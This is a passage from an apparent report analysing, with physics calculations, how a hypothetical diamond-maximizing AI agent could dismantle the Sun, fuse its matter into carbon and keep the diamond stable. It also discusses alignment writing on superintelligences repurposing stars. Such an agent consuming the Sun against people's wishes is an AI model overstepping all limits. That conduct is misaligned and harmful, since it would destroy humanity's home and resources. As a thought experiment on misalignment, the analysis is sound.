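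The energy needed to remove matter from the Sun is easier to establish than the engineering. Lifting matter from the Sun's surface and out of its gravity takes $GM/R$, or 1.9×10¹¹ J per kilogram, about a fiftieth of the figure for a white dwarf. (Harry's table of resources gives a tenth of the solar value, apparently by mistake.) Scoggins and Kipping's scheme for holding the Sun's brightness steady requires removing about 2×10¹⁹ kg a year, a fiftieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. The theoretical minimum power for this is 0.03 per cent of the Sun's output, but a real process would need 3 per cent by Matloff's estimate.

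At that pace, removing the whole Sun would take 100 billion years, far longer than the Sun has left. Scoggins and Kipping also consider removing mass ten times faster, which would use at most a third of the Sun's output and could eventually turn it into a red dwarf. They call capturing the energy and storing the lifted mass in a stable orbit "massive hurdles". Keeping the stored hydrogen from igniting would be simple in principle, because the Sun's matter would stop fusing if it were divided among more than a dozen well-separated bodies, each below 0.08 solar masses.

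The gravitational binding energy of the whole Sun, the energy needed to pull all its matter apart against gravity, is about 6×10¹¹ times a trillion billion billion joules in everyday words, or more usefully

$$\frac{3}{2}\,\frac{GM^2}{R} \approx 6\times10^{41}\ \text{J}$$

The factor of 3/2 is an approximation for a star whose mass is concentrated towards the centre. The Sun's heat already supplies about half of the binding energy. Fusing all the Sun's hydrogen and helium into carbon would release about 10⁴⁵ J, well over a thousand times the binding energy. At perfect efficiency, the energy from fusing one kilogram of hydrogen could lift about 3,600 kg of material off the Sun, and even with Matloff's figure for the energy required, it could lift 36 kg. Fusion would therefore release far more energy than the agent needs to overcome the Sun's gravity, and the agent's difficulty would be getting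 rid of the surplus.

### The limit set by heat

Almost all the energy from fusion ends up as heat, and the carbon cannot become diamond until that heat is gone. At the Sun's output of 3.8×10²⁶ watts, radiating away 10⁴⁵ J would take about 80 billion years, six times the age of the universe.

A brighter body would finish sooner, but gravity can hold a body together only up to a certain brightness. Light pushes on whatever it strikes. In hot gas it mostly strikes free electrons, which pull the nuclei along with them. The push and the pull of gravity both weaken with the square of the distance, so whichever is stronger near the surface is stronger everywhere outside it. The brightness at which they balance is the Eddington limit. Above it, the body blows its own outer layers away. For ionised hydrogen the limit is

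$$L = \frac{4\pi G M m_\text{H} c}{\sigma_\text{T}}$$

where $m_\text{H}$ is the mass of a hydrogen atom, $c$ the speed of light and $\sigma_\text{T}$ the Thomson cross-section, the effective target area that an electron presents to light. With the values that Bressan and Shepherd give for these, a body of the Sun's mass could shine at up to 1.3×10³¹ watts, some 33,000 times the Sun's present output.

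If fusion releases an energy $q$ per kilogram, the total is $qM$, and the shortest time in which the body can radiate it is

$$t = \frac{qM}{L} = \frac{q\,\sigma_\text{T}}{4\pi G m_\text{H} c}$$

The mass cancels out. For the Sun's mixture of hydrogen and helium, $q$ is about 5.2×10¹⁴ J per kilogram and $t$ is about 2.6 million years. In practice $t$ would be somewhat shorter, because helium has half as many electrons per kilogram as hydrogen, so the push on each kilogram is half as strong. An agent starting with pure helium would need only about 150,000 years. These times are this report's own calculations.

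Dividing the matter among many small bodies would not help, because each body's limit shrinks in proportion to its mass. The result agrees with the hydrogen-burning lifetimes of a few million years that Bressan and Shepherd give for the most massive stars, which shine closest to the limit.

This delay matters only to an agent that discounts the future. Such an agent would accept the delay at a discount rate of one part in a million a year, when it is worth waiting up to 5.9 million years, but not at one per cent a year, when the limit is 589 years.

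Reactors spread out through space would not depend on gravity to hold them together, so the Eddington limit would not apply to them as it does to stars. They would, however, need radiators to shed their heat. To finish in 10,000 years, the agent would have to radiate about 3×10³³ watts. At 1,000 kelvin, that would take a total radiator area equal to the surface of a sphere 15 times as wide as Neptune's orbit.

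### Bodies built for burning

Only gravity is known to hold fusing helium together for long, so the most conservative design for a carbon factory is an artificial star. The agent could avoid much of the waste in natural stars by choosing the artificial star's mass.

In the hydrogen stage, the agent would have to choose between burning more of the hydrogen and burning it faster. A small red dwarf burns nearly all of its hydrogen but takes trillions of years, compared with about ten billion for a star of the Sun's mass. To approach the few million years that the heat limit allows, the agent would have to combine the matter of many stars into one. Light supplies a larger share of the pressure in heavier stars, and above a certain mass it makes them unstable. Adams and Laughlin's approximate formula puts that limit at about 100 solar masses for material like the Sun's. The agent would also have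 to extract the helium before the core began to burn it uncontrolled.

The helium stage can work in a body much smaller than the Sun. The smallest model that ignites in *Very low mass white dwarfs with a C-O core* (2009) has 0.33 solar masses, and *Mass distribution for single-lined hot subdwarf stars in LAMOST* (2023) puts the minimum core at about 0.3. The threshold is higher, at 0.5, in ordinary small stars like the Sun, because the core grows slowly and becomes so dense that quantum effects among its electrons hold it up. This state, called degeneracy, provides pressure without heat, so the core can stay too cool to ignite until it is quite heavy. In stars above about two solar masses, the core contracts quickly and reaches 100 million kelvin before it becomes degenerate. A builder could get the same advantage by assembling its helium hot.

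Starting hot would also avoid the risk of an explosion. When degenerate helium ignites, the extra heat barely raises the pressure, so the gas doesn't expand and cool as usual. The temperature and the reaction rate drive each other up until the core expands. Bressan and Shepherd say this helium flash turns about 5 per cent of the helium into carbon in a very short time, and that it could destroy the star if heat did not spread outwards to less dense layers.

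A small helium body has its own drawbacks. The 0.33-solar-mass model takes about 800 million years to use up the helium at its centre, and the convective core where helium burns reaches only about 0.1 solar masses in models of this kind. The agent would have to stir in the rest of the helium and keep removing carbon before too much of it became oxygen. It should also finish while the body is still hot and swollen, because once the fuel runs out, the body contracts into a white dwarf, and lifting material off it takes far more energy.

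### What reactors can and cannot do

Fusion reactors on Earth are designed for a much easier reaction, the fusion of deuterium and tritium. Tammy Ma, who directs fusion technology at Livermore, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that the two fuse if they are dense enough and hot enough for long enough. Researchers combine these requirements in the Lawson criteria, which *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) uses to compare different kinds of experiments. Magnetic machines hold a thin plasma for a long time, while laser machines crush a tiny capsule of fuel, which must burn before it flies apart.

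The best result so far came from Livermore's National Ignition Facility on 7 April 2025, when lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules to a target that released 8.6 megajoules (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). The laboratory still listed this as its record in March 2026. The gain of 4.13 excludes the much larger amount of electricity that the lasers use. The shot fused only about 25 millionths of a gram of fuel. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that damage to the optics later forced a temporary limit on laser energy.

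No fusion power plant exists. In October 2026 the Canadian company General Fusion announced that its machine had heated plasma past 12 million degrees (MindLounge, *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant*, 2026). About 70 per cent of fusion companies still expect to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s (Banks, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*, 2026).

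Success with deuterium and tritium would bring a carbon maker only slightly closer to its goal. A helium nucleus has two protons, so two of them repel each other four times as strongly as deuterium and tritium do at the same distance, and the beryllium-8 they form repels the third helium nucleus eight times as strongly. Fusing helium into carbon also releases only about a sixth as much energy per kilogram. The greatest difficulty is that three nuclei have to meet almost at once. Halving the density therefore quadruples the time a helium nucleus takes to fuse, compared with doubling it in a deuterium–tritium plasma.

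Real fusion machines can't be used to turn helium into carbon because their fuel is either too thin or compressed too briefly. A magnetic reactor typically holds about 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre. At that density, the burning-time formula for the triple-alpha process gives some 5×10²¹ years for helium to fuse, even at the ideal temperature of 1.5 billion kelvin. A laser capsule is far denser. If we generously assume 1,000 g/cm³, the time falls to 20 hours, but the capsule stays compressed for only about a ten-billionth of a second.

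A thin helium plasma would also lose energy far faster than triple-alpha fusion supplies it, because its electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. The plasma would have to be opaque enough to trap its own radiation, as the inside of a star is.

Harry's paper contains one of the few published sketches of a helium reactor. The reactor would float 6,500 km deep inside Jupiter, where a surrounding pressure of 4 billion pascals would help magnets confine a plasma at around 100 million kelvin. It would make carbon by the triple-alpha process, add two protons to each nucleus and release nitrogen as waste. A diamond maximizer would skip the proton step and keep the carbon. But if the plasma's pressure is no greater than the surrounding pressure, helium at 100 million kelvin has a density of only about 6×10⁻⁶ g/cm³ and would take around 10²⁸ years to burn. Even at the best temperature for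 that pressure, roughly 900 million kelvin, it would take quadrillions of years. Burning helium within a decade at 200 million kelvin requires about 10¹⁹ pascals, billions of times the pressure Harry proposes.

Such a pressure is physically possible, since the cores of stars reach it, but nobody has a design for producing it steadily without a star's gravity. The table compares the routes for the Sun.

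| Route | Carbon obtained (solar masses) | Time | Energy to lift a kilogram | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the white dwarf | 0.14 to 0.24 | 8 billion years | 10¹³ J | Lifting the carbon |
| Lift the gas and burn it in built bodies | Up to 0.98 | Millions to billions of years | 2×10¹¹ J from the Sun, plus removal from the new bodies | Lifting, storage, assembly and sorting |
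| Lift the gas and burn it in reactors | Up to 0.98 | Set by the reactors and radiators | 2×10¹¹ J | The same, and the reactor itself |

Dismantling stars looks like the best route for a patient agent. It relies on reactions that astronomers already observe in stars, and it recovers the hydrogen that a dying Sun would expel.

### Dismantled stars in writing on AI alignment

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that is repurposing stars by the end. Their online supplement defends that ending under the heading *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* It describes pulling hydrogen out of a star and fusing it in a specialised reactor that captures nearly all the energy. The supplement calls the exact technologies speculative, but says it is easier to predict that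 a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits, whatever machines it used.

The AI in that story wants energy, and the helium or carbon left over is waste. A diamond maximizer would want that helium or carbon and would have to dispose of most of the energy. Both have a reason to take the star apart, but a reactor designed for one might suit the other badly.

Jessica Taylor is more specific in *On Eating the Sun*, a January 2025 post, where she argues that advanced AI will probably turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into computers and other machines within 10,000 years. She reasons that an ideal machine's total energy limits its computing power, and nearly all of that energy is in its mass. The Sun has almost all the mass within four light-years. Since reversible computers could in principle run on very little energy, the AI would use the Sun mainly as building material.

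Commenters on the post objected to the timescale. One pointed out that the Sun's gravitational binding energy equals about 20 million years of its output, and that doing the work quickly would create a lot of waste heat. Another thought the argument depended on the claim about speed, and that Taylor had "barely argued for" it. She replied that a superintelligence would have enough new technology to find a way, and that the AI would reshape the Sun's matter without having to use up its energy. She also conceded that the argument could be better and might need more physics than she knew.

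By a rough estimate, using 20 million years of solar output in 10,000 years means running at about 2,000 times the Sun's brightness, well below the Eddington limit of 33,000 times. An efficient process could therefore meet Taylor's deadline without breaking any physical law considered here. But at Matloff's figure for energy per kilogram, the process would exceed the limit about tenfold. Taylor's forecast depends on efficiency, which nobody can estimate for machines that do not exist. Turning the Sun into carbon in the same time is much harder, because the fusion releases thousands of times more energy than lifting requires.

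One commenter suggested powering the work with a swarm of fusion reactors, each producing 10¹¹ watts and weighing 1,000 tonnes, and estimated that enough reactors to match the Sun's power output would weigh a ten-thousandth as much as Mercury. The comment's own figures give about three-thousandths. A swarm that could meet the 10,000-year deadline would weigh more than the Earth, though most of its material could come from the Sun.

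Other objections were moral. One commenter argued that many people will want to keep living on Earth under the real Sun, and that no government respecting their rights would dismantle it. The commenter added that humanity could take apart neighbouring stars instead and lose at most a few years. In a later exchange, a commenter replied that even a two-year delay would put some 200 galaxies permanently out of reach. Somebody else asked why that should count as a loss, when nobody could use those galaxies for billions of years. Another proposal was to remove two-thirds of the Sun's mass, leaving a red dwarf that would shine for trillions of years, and to use mirrors to direct more of its light to Earth.

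The long comment's author also doubted that a misaligned AI would necessarily dismantle the Sun, because it would do so only if it valued every additional unit of resources as much as the last, and the first AI to take control might not. A diamond maximizer values resources this way by definition.

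## Turning the carbon into diamond and keeping it

Carbon newly made by helium fusion adds nothing to the diamond count. At 200 million kelvin, the particles around it have about 26,000 eV each on average, and removing even carbon's most tightly bound electron takes only 490 eV, so the nuclei are bare. A nucleus and its six free electrons together have about 180,000 eV of random motion. The agent has to remove that energy, and then about 1,000 eV more as the electrons bind to the nucleus, before the atom can join a crystal, which releases the last 7 eV.

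If the agent only cooled the carbon vapour at low pressure, it would condense mostly into soot and graphite, which do not count as diamond. Manufacturers make diamond by squeezing graphite at 5 or 6 billion pascals (gigapascals, GPa) and about 1,500 °C, or by growing it from a thin gas of methane and hydrogen. The agent could use either method, or pile up enough carbon for gravity to compress it into diamond, though too much gravity would produce a different kind of crystal.

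### Why a crystallized white dwarf scores zero

The core of an old white dwarf is probably a crystal, and much of it is carbon. But it has no covalent bonds, so it is not diamond, although popular accounts often describe such a star as a diamond the size of the Earth.

At a million grams per cubic centimetre, a modest density for a white dwarf, neighbouring carbon nuclei are about 3 picometres (trillionths of a metre) apart, compared with 154 in diamond. Even the innermost electrons of an ordinary carbon atom orbit at about 9 picometres, so in a white dwarf there is no room for electrons to belong to one nucleus, or for two nuclei to share a pair. The electrons spread out almost uniformly, and the nuclei, which repel one another, settle into the arrangement that keeps them farthest apart. In theory, each nucleus has eight nearest neighbours. The diamond count requires bonds to exactly four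 neighbours, so $b_i$ is zero throughout the core.

The crystal forms when electrical repulsion becomes much stronger than random motion. Physicists compare the two with the ratio

$$\Gamma = \frac{Z^2 e^2}{4\pi\varepsilon_0\, a\, kT}$$

where $Z$ is the number of protons in each nucleus, $e$ the charge of a proton, $\varepsilon_0$ the electric constant and $a$ the radius of the sphere that each nucleus has to itself. Freezing happens at a $\Gamma$ of about 175. For pure carbon at a million grams per cubic centimetre, that means a temperature of 2 million kelvin, at which any diamond would be a plasma.

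Nobody can make such matter in a laboratory. The best evidence for the crystals comes from *Core crystallisation in evolving white dwarf stars from a pile-up* (Tremblay, Fontaine and colleagues, 2019), which used the European satellite Gaia's measurements of 15,109 white dwarfs within about 330 light-years. Freezing releases latent heat, as it does in water, and this delays a white dwarf's cooling by about a billion years. White dwarfs should therefore be unusually common at the brightness and colour where their cores freeze. Heavier ones should freeze while they are hotter, so the excess should form a band that cuts across the cooling tracks.

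Gaia's data contain such a band. Tremblay's group considered mergers and mass loss as explanations, but neither would link a star's mass so closely to its temperature. The group ran three simulations of white dwarfs of 0.9 to 1.1 solar masses. The observations ruled out the one without latent heat. Adding latent heat improved the fit, and the best fit also included the energy released as oxygen sinks and carbon rises during freezing.

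The fit was still imperfect, because the real excess is narrower and taller than the simulated one. *Toward Precision Cosmochronology* (2020) recalculated how carbon–oxygen mixtures freeze, partly to address this. *A Crystallizing White Dwarf in a Sirius-Like Quadruple System* (2023) attributes the mismatch to another source of energy in the core. These disagreements are about how long the cooling stalls, and they don't weaken the case for crystallization.

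The core isn't pure carbon either. According to *On the Measurement of Fundamental Parameters of White Dwarfs* (2019), models with pure carbon cores put the freezing at the wrong temperatures, and a mixture of carbon and oxygen fits better. If the agent could turn equal masses of carbon and oxygen into a diamond-like crystal with the atoms placed at random, only about one carbon atom in nine would have four carbon neighbours, so it would have to sort the elements first. Freezing would help a little, since it leaves the outer part of the core richer in carbon.

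The agent could not cut a piece out of a white dwarf and keep it, because the pressure inside is billions of times higher than diamond can withstand. Without that pressure, the piece would expand violently into gas, and the agent would have to cool and condense the carbon just as it would carbon from a reactor.

### What pressure does to diamond

The table gives the approximate pressure ranges in which each form of cold carbon is the most stable. *From diamond to BC8 to simple cubic and back* (Martoňák, Galitskiy and colleagues, 2025) gives the two upper boundaries, which are theoretical values.

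| Pressure (GPa) | Most stable form | Neighbours per atom | Adds to the diamond count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 | Graphite | 3 | No |
| 2 to 1,000 | Diamond | 4 | Yes |
| 1,000 to 3,000 | BC8 | 4 | Yes, read literally |
| Above 3,000 | Simple cubic | 6 | No |

A thousand gigapascals is one terapascal (TPa), about ten million times atmospheric pressure. BC8 packs its atoms more densely than diamond. It still keeps the tetrahedral arrangement of four nearest neighbours, as the physicist Jon Eggert explains in Stark (2024), *Supercomputer Simulations of Super-Diamond Suggest a Path to Its Creation*. An agent with the literal definition would have no reason to avoid BC8. Fourfold bonding is predicted to end at about 3 TPa, where carbon becomes simple cubic, with its atoms at the corners of stacked cubes.

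BC8 was only a prediction for about forty years. Diamond's bonds are so strong that it tends to survive at pressures where BC8 would be more stable, and experimenters have squeezed it to 2 TPa without seeing any change. *Extreme Metastability of Diamond and its Transformation to BC8 Post-Diamond Phase* (Nguyen-Cong, Willman and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of millions of atoms in which the diamond had to melt first, and BC8 then grew from the liquid within a narrow range of conditions.

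In November 2026, Sun, Chen and colleagues in China reported doing almost exactly this in *Single-crystal X-ray diffraction of BC8 carbon near terapascal pressures*. They fired a laser pulse lasting a billionth of a second at a single crystal of diamond. The shock exceeded 1.1 TPa and melted the carbon, which began to freeze again as the pressure fell. They used an X-ray pulse of the same length to record the spots that a crystal produces by scattering X-rays in particular directions.

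The spacing and angles of the spots matched BC8. In the better of two shots, three spots fitted a single crystal orientation to within half a degree. Three is not many, and the crystal seems to have been somewhat distorted. But some spots appeared where perfect diamond produces none, and the two shots gave nearly identical densities of about 7.2 g/cm³, twice that of ordinary diamond. BC8 is therefore by far the most likely explanation.

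The agent would need to be careful between 2 and 3 TPa. In Martoňák's simulations, diamond at 2.1 TPa and 2,500 to 4,000 kelvin turned into the simple cubic form, although BC8 should be more stable there. Lowering the simulated pressure to 1.5 TPa reversed the damage by turning the carbon into BC8. At 0.1 TPa and 3,000 kelvin, BC8 became a mixture of ordinary diamond and hexagonal diamond, which stacks the same layers in a different order. Atoms in both have four neighbours. *Metastable Carbon at Extreme Conditions* (2022) found that between 0.1 and 1 TPa, only mixtures of these two stackings come close to ordinary diamond in energy. A solid carbon body with pressures in that range would therefore be made almost entirely of atoms that count.

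Heat sets another limit. Diamond, BC8 and liquid carbon can coexist at about 830 GPa and 7,200 kelvin, according to earlier work by Sun's group. In a hotter interior, the carbon would be liquid, and its atoms would not have lasting bonds to four neighbours.

### The largest possible diamond

The pressure inside a large body comes from the weight of the material above. At a distance $r$ from the centre of a body with uniform density $\rho$, only the mass inside that radius pulls inwards, so gravity there is $\frac{4\pi}{3}G\rho r$. Adding up the weight from the centre to the surface at radius $R$ gives the central pressure

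$$P = \frac{2\pi}{3}\, G \rho^2 R^2$$

Solving for $R$ gives the mass at which the centre reaches a chosen pressure:

$$M = \frac{4\pi}{3\rho^2}\left(\frac{3P}{2\pi G}\right)^{3/2}$$

With diamond's ordinary density of 3.5 g/cm³ and a limit of 1 TPa, the radius is 24,000 km and the mass is 34 times the Earth's.

This limit is too high, because diamond at 1 TPa is about twice as dense as at the surface, and the permitted mass falls with the square of the density. If the whole body had the density that Sun's group measured for BC8, the limit would be 8 Earth masses. The real value is between the two, since only the centre is fully compressed. The table gives values calculated for this report with the Vinet equation, a standard formula for how solids compress, and a stiffness of 443 GPa for diamond. The last column shows how many such bodies the agent would need to hold the 327,000 Earth masses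 of carbon from a fully converted Sun.

| Pressure at the centre | Mass ignoring compression (Earths) | Mass with compression (Earths) | Bodies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TPa, where diamond gives way to BC8 | 34 | 12 | 28,000 |
| 3 TPa, where fourfold bonding ends | 180 | 30 | 11,000 |

The second row is less certain because it uses diamond's compressibility for BC8. If the pressure went slightly over 3 TPa, only the atoms near the centre would stop counting. But if all the carbon were put in one place, 327,000 Earth masses of diamond would collapse into a white dwarf and the diamond count would drop to zero.

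The agent would have to keep the bodies apart for as long as it wanted them to count. Orbits would not keep them apart indefinitely. In *Time without end*, a set of lectures on the far future of the universe, Dyson (1979) estimates that an orbit like the Earth's would decay through gravitational waves in about 10²⁰ years, if passing stars did not disrupt it much sooner. Sending the bodies off in different directions would be safer.

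Assembling a diamond of 12 Earth masses would also release roughly three times as much energy from gravity as from bonding, enough to melt the body many times over. The agent would have to add material slowly or let it cool between layers. It could avoid most of this heat by making smaller diamonds, which score just as well per atom because surface atoms with a missing neighbour would be a negligible fraction of anything larger than a pebble.

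### Keeping it from turning into graphite

One advantage of large bodies is that the pressure inside them can make diamond more stable than graphite. At low pressure, graphite has slightly less energy than diamond, so every diamond on the Earth's surface could in principle turn into graphite. This doesn't happen at room temperature because strong bonds between the atoms would have to break first.

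A rough calculation shows how much temperature matters. Suppose an atom needs 7 eV, the energy binding it in the crystal, to break free, and gets ten trillion chances a second. Its escape would take about 10⁹⁷ years on average at 300 kelvin, but only about half a day at 2,000 kelvin. The true barrier depends on the crystal's surface and defects, but an agent that kept its diamonds cold could ignore this kind of decay for a very long time.

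Cold does not stop it altogether, because atoms can also tunnel through the barrier. Dyson estimates the waiting time as

$$T = T_0\, e^{S}, \qquad S \approx \sqrt{\frac{8 M U d^2}{\hbar^2}}$$

where $T_0$ is the time of one natural vibration, $M$ the mass of the moving atom, $U$ and $d$ the height and thickness of the barrier, and $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. For iron atoms, with a barrier of about 1.4 eV and half an ångström (an ångström is 100 picometres), he gets some 10⁶⁵ years. On that timescale, he concludes, even the hardest rock flows like a liquid.

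Diamond could last for a much shorter or much longer time than iron. Carbon atoms are lighter, which makes tunnelling easier, and with Dyson's barrier the estimate is only about 10¹⁹ years. But diamond's bonds are unusually strong, and a 7 eV barrier as thick as the distance between neighbouring atoms gives more than 10²⁰⁰ years. The estimate depends exponentially on the barrier, so small changes in the barrier alter it enormously, and no single figure for diamond is reliable.

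Pressure protects diamond more dependably than a high energy barrier does. Above about 2 GPa, diamond is more stable than graphite, so atoms that tunnel out of place will tend to end up in diamond again. In a diamond of 12 Earth masses, the pressure reaches 2 GPa less than 30 km below the surface. Under half a per cent of the mass lies above that depth, so nearly all the diamond would be safe from turning into graphite, however long the agent waited.

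### If protons decay

No chemical precaution would protect the diamond if its nuclei fell apart. No one has observed baryon number change, but *Experimental Tests of Baryon and Lepton Number Conservation* (Takhistov, 2026) explains that no known principle of physics guarantees its conservation. In the standard theory of particles, its conservation is a by-product of which particles exist and how they interact. Many proposed extensions allow a proton to decay, for example into a positron and a pion, a short-lived particle that turns into gamma rays.

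Physicists look for this by watching many protons at once. A tonne of water has about 3×10²⁹ of them, and Super-Kamiokande, a detector in Japan, is a tank holding 50,000 tonnes of water, with more than 11,000 light sensors facing inward. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) reports no candidates for decay into a positron and a pion in 22 years of data, so a proton takes more than 2.4×10³⁴ years on average to decay in that way. *Exploring the Supersymmetric Grand Unified Theories with Gauge Mediation* (2026) still uses this limit.

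Protons might decay mainly in some other way, so physicists have to test each possibility separately. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (Abe, Abe and colleagues, 2026) reports Super-Kamiokande's first search for decays that produce two pions. The search found one candidate for each decay, about what background neutrinos would cause, and set lower limits on the proton's lifetime of 7.2×10³³ and 4.5×10³³ years, respectively. A larger detector, Hyper-Kamiokande, will begin operating in 2028. According to the *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026), it and two other new detectors should reach about 10³⁵ years for the decay into a positron and a pion.

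A carbon atom in a diamond would count as diamond for much less time than a proton lasts on average. If one of carbon-12's six protons decays, the nucleus becomes boron-11 or something lighter. If a neutron decays, the nucleus becomes carbon-11, which soon turns into boron too. The atom also stops counting when any of its four neighbours is lost, so it counts only while all sixty protons and neutrons in the five nuclei survive. If each lasted 2.4×10³⁴ years on average, the atom would count for about 4×10³² years.

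The gamma rays from a decay would do further damage. Adams and Laughlin estimate that in a white dwarf, each decay causes about one other nucleus to lose a proton or neutron. In a diamond large enough to absorb the gamma rays, this could roughly double the losses. At this rate of decay, a diamond of 12 Earth masses would give off about five watts, so heat would not be a problem.

The agent could repair its diamonds by removing the boron and rebuilding it into carbon. Twelve boron-11 nuclei have as many protons and neutrons in total as eleven carbon-12 nuclei, and the conversion would release energy. With perfect repairs, the amount of diamond would fall only as fast as the protons and neutrons disappeared. The total diamond count would be up to 60 times as high as without repairs, so a maximizer would have reason to keep its nuclear equipment long after it had used up the last hydrogen.

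How long protons last, if they decay at all, depends on physics far beyond present experiments. In the simplest theories, the lifetime grows with the fourth power of the mass of an undiscovered particle. For a mass equivalent to 10²⁵ eV, Adams and Laughlin's formula gives 10³⁷ years, while the 2026 supersymmetry paper gives 10³⁵. Adams and Laughlin also list slower routes, including one through microscopic black holes, and suggest that protons decay within 10²⁰⁰ years. Carroll's Core Theory has a cutoff of at least 10¹¹ eV, and these processes may involve energies a hundred trillion times higher. The agent could use known physics to plan its fusion, but not to work out how long the resulting diamonds would last.

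Proton decay would also mean that the agent doesn't have to compare infinite totals. If every proton and neutron eventually decays and the agent can't replace them, the diamond count is finite with or without fusion.

### If protons last forever

Even if protons are stable, a diamond would not be permanent. Even at absolute zero, two neighbouring carbon nuclei have a tiny chance of tunnelling through the repulsion between them and fusing. Dyson applied his tunnelling formula to this too, and concluded that elements lighter than iron would gradually fuse and heavier ones would break up, until all ordinary matter had become iron after about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years.

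That figure is for the last and slowest step, in which two nuclei combine to make iron. Carbon would go much earlier. For two nuclei that combine into one with $A$ protons and neutrons, $Z$ of them protons, Dyson's exponent is approximately

$$S \approx 30\, A^{1/2} Z^{5/6}$$

Two carbon-12 nuclei fuse into magnesium-24 ($A = 24$, $Z = 12$), which gives a fusion time of about 10⁴⁹⁰ years. The diamonds would therefore be gone after a negligible fraction of the time the universe would take to turn to iron. Each fusion would remove eight atoms from the count, the two that fused and the six bonded to them.

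Pressure keeps diamond from turning into graphite, but it also pushes the nuclei closer together, which makes fusion more likely. Adams and Laughlin's figures imply that carbon at a million grams per cubic centimetre would fuse in very roughly 10¹⁹⁵ years, sooner than at lower densities, because its nuclei have a much thinner barrier to cross. An agent that expected protons to last forever might therefore prefer many small diamonds to a few large ones, if it could keep the small ones from becoming graphite.

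Other processes could destroy the diamond first. *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants* (2024) argues that gravity makes white dwarfs and neutron stars emit particles until they evaporate, even if protons are stable. If the argument is right and extends to less dense objects, it would also limit how long diamonds can last.

Repairs would be harder than with proton decay. Splitting magnesium-24 back into two carbon nuclei takes 13.9 MeV, about two million times the energy released by bonding one carbon atom into diamond. The agent would have to find that energy long after the last star had gone out. It could save some of the energy released by each fusion, or set aside hydrogen as fuel at the start, but it would not yet have made that hydrogen into diamond.

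## What an agent that models only atoms would do

Every plan so far has come from an agent that knows nuclear physics. An agent that models only chemistry would represent atoms as moving, bonding and separating, but never changing from one element to another. It could still make a great deal of diamond, but it would never try to make carbon from other elements.

### The best plan in a world of permanent elements

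Chemical reactions obey one conservation law for each element. *What makes a reaction network "chemical"?* (2022) treats this as a matter of definition: atoms are what every chemical reaction preserves. If the world contains $n_x$ molecules of each substance $x$, with $c_x$ carbon atoms apiece, the total number of carbon atoms is

$$N_\text{C} = \sum_x c_x\, n_x$$

and no reaction changes it. *Dynamical mean-field theory* (2022) gives the example of slaked lime absorbing carbon dioxide:

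$$\mathrm{Ca(OH)_2 + CO_2 \rightarrow CaCO_3 + H_2O}$$

There is one carbon atom on each side of the equation. Growing diamond from methane doesn't create carbon either, since the carbon in the crystal was already in the gas.

At any moment the agent can have at most $N_\text{C}$ carbon atoms in diamond, so over a time $T$ its diamond count cannot exceed $N_\text{C}T$. The best plan is to convert all the carbon within reach to diamond as early as possible, protect the crystals, and stop. Hydrogen and helium are useful only as tools or fuel for chemical reactions.

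This agent could still do enormous damage, since it would have a reason to take the Sun apart for its carbon. It would then discard the hydrogen and helium, even though fusing them could produce several hundred times as much carbon.

Scientists use models with permanent elements every day. An interatomic potential gives the energy of a group of atoms, and its slope gives the forces on them. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) describes how neural networks now learn such potentials from quantum-mechanical calculations. *UMA*, a family of models from Meta, learned from half a billion atomic structures, according to *UMA* (2025). The inputs, as *Graph atomic cluster expansion for foundational machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) puts it for a similar model, are atomic positions and chemical species. With $\mathbf{r}_i$ for the position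 of atom $i$ and $z_i$ for its element, the force is

$$\mathbf{F}_i = -\frac{\partial}{\partial \mathbf{r}_i}\, E(\mathbf{r}_1, z_1;\, \mathbf{r}_2, z_2;\, \ldots)$$

The forces change the positions, but nothing in the simulation changes $z_i$. A planner that tested its ideas only in such a simulation might find better ways to grow diamond, but its simulated helium would remain helium at any temperature.

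### A conservation law that is only approximate

Nuclear reactions conserve electric charge and baryon number, but not the number of atoms of each element. Helium fusion, alpha capture and radioactive decay can therefore change the amount of carbon. The chemist's law that atoms of each element are conserved is still a good approximation when the changes from these processes over the relevant period are tiny compared with the amount of carbon present.

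The law that atoms never change from one element to another is nearly exact on Earth. A gram of natural carbon loses roughly one atom every five seconds as its carbon-14 decays, or about one part in 10¹⁶ per year, far too little to detect by weighing. But the law is useless in helium at 200 million kelvin and 10,000 g/cm³, where half the helium burns in about 15 years, mostly to carbon.

The two exceptions need different repairs. Someone could cover fusion by adding a rule to the atomic model that turns hot, dense helium into carbon at a given rate. No such rule can handle carbon-14 exactly, because the model gives carbon-12 and carbon-14 the same label. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) states the general principle that if two interventions look the same in a coarse model but have different effects in a detailed one, the coarse model cannot match the detailed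 one in both cases. Adding a carbon-12 atom to a crystal and adding a carbon-14 atom are two such interventions.

### Could the agent tell that something was missing?

Physicists can tell where to trust an effective quantum field theory, as Carroll points out, because they know how the neglected physics enters the equations. Beyond the first few terms, each term is divided by a power of the cutoff energy $\Lambda$, and its coefficient is normally near 1. A term proportional to $(E/\Lambda)^2$ therefore contributes about a millionth when the energy $E$ is a thousandth of the cutoff, and becomes important as $E$ approaches $\Lambda$.

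This argument assumes quantum mechanics, relativity, and that distant events do not influence each other. A model of atoms from around 1900 includes neither quantum mechanics nor relativity. Its rule that carbon stays carbon does not specify an energy above which the rule may fail, so the agent could find the rule's limits only by observation, as with Newton's theory of gravity.

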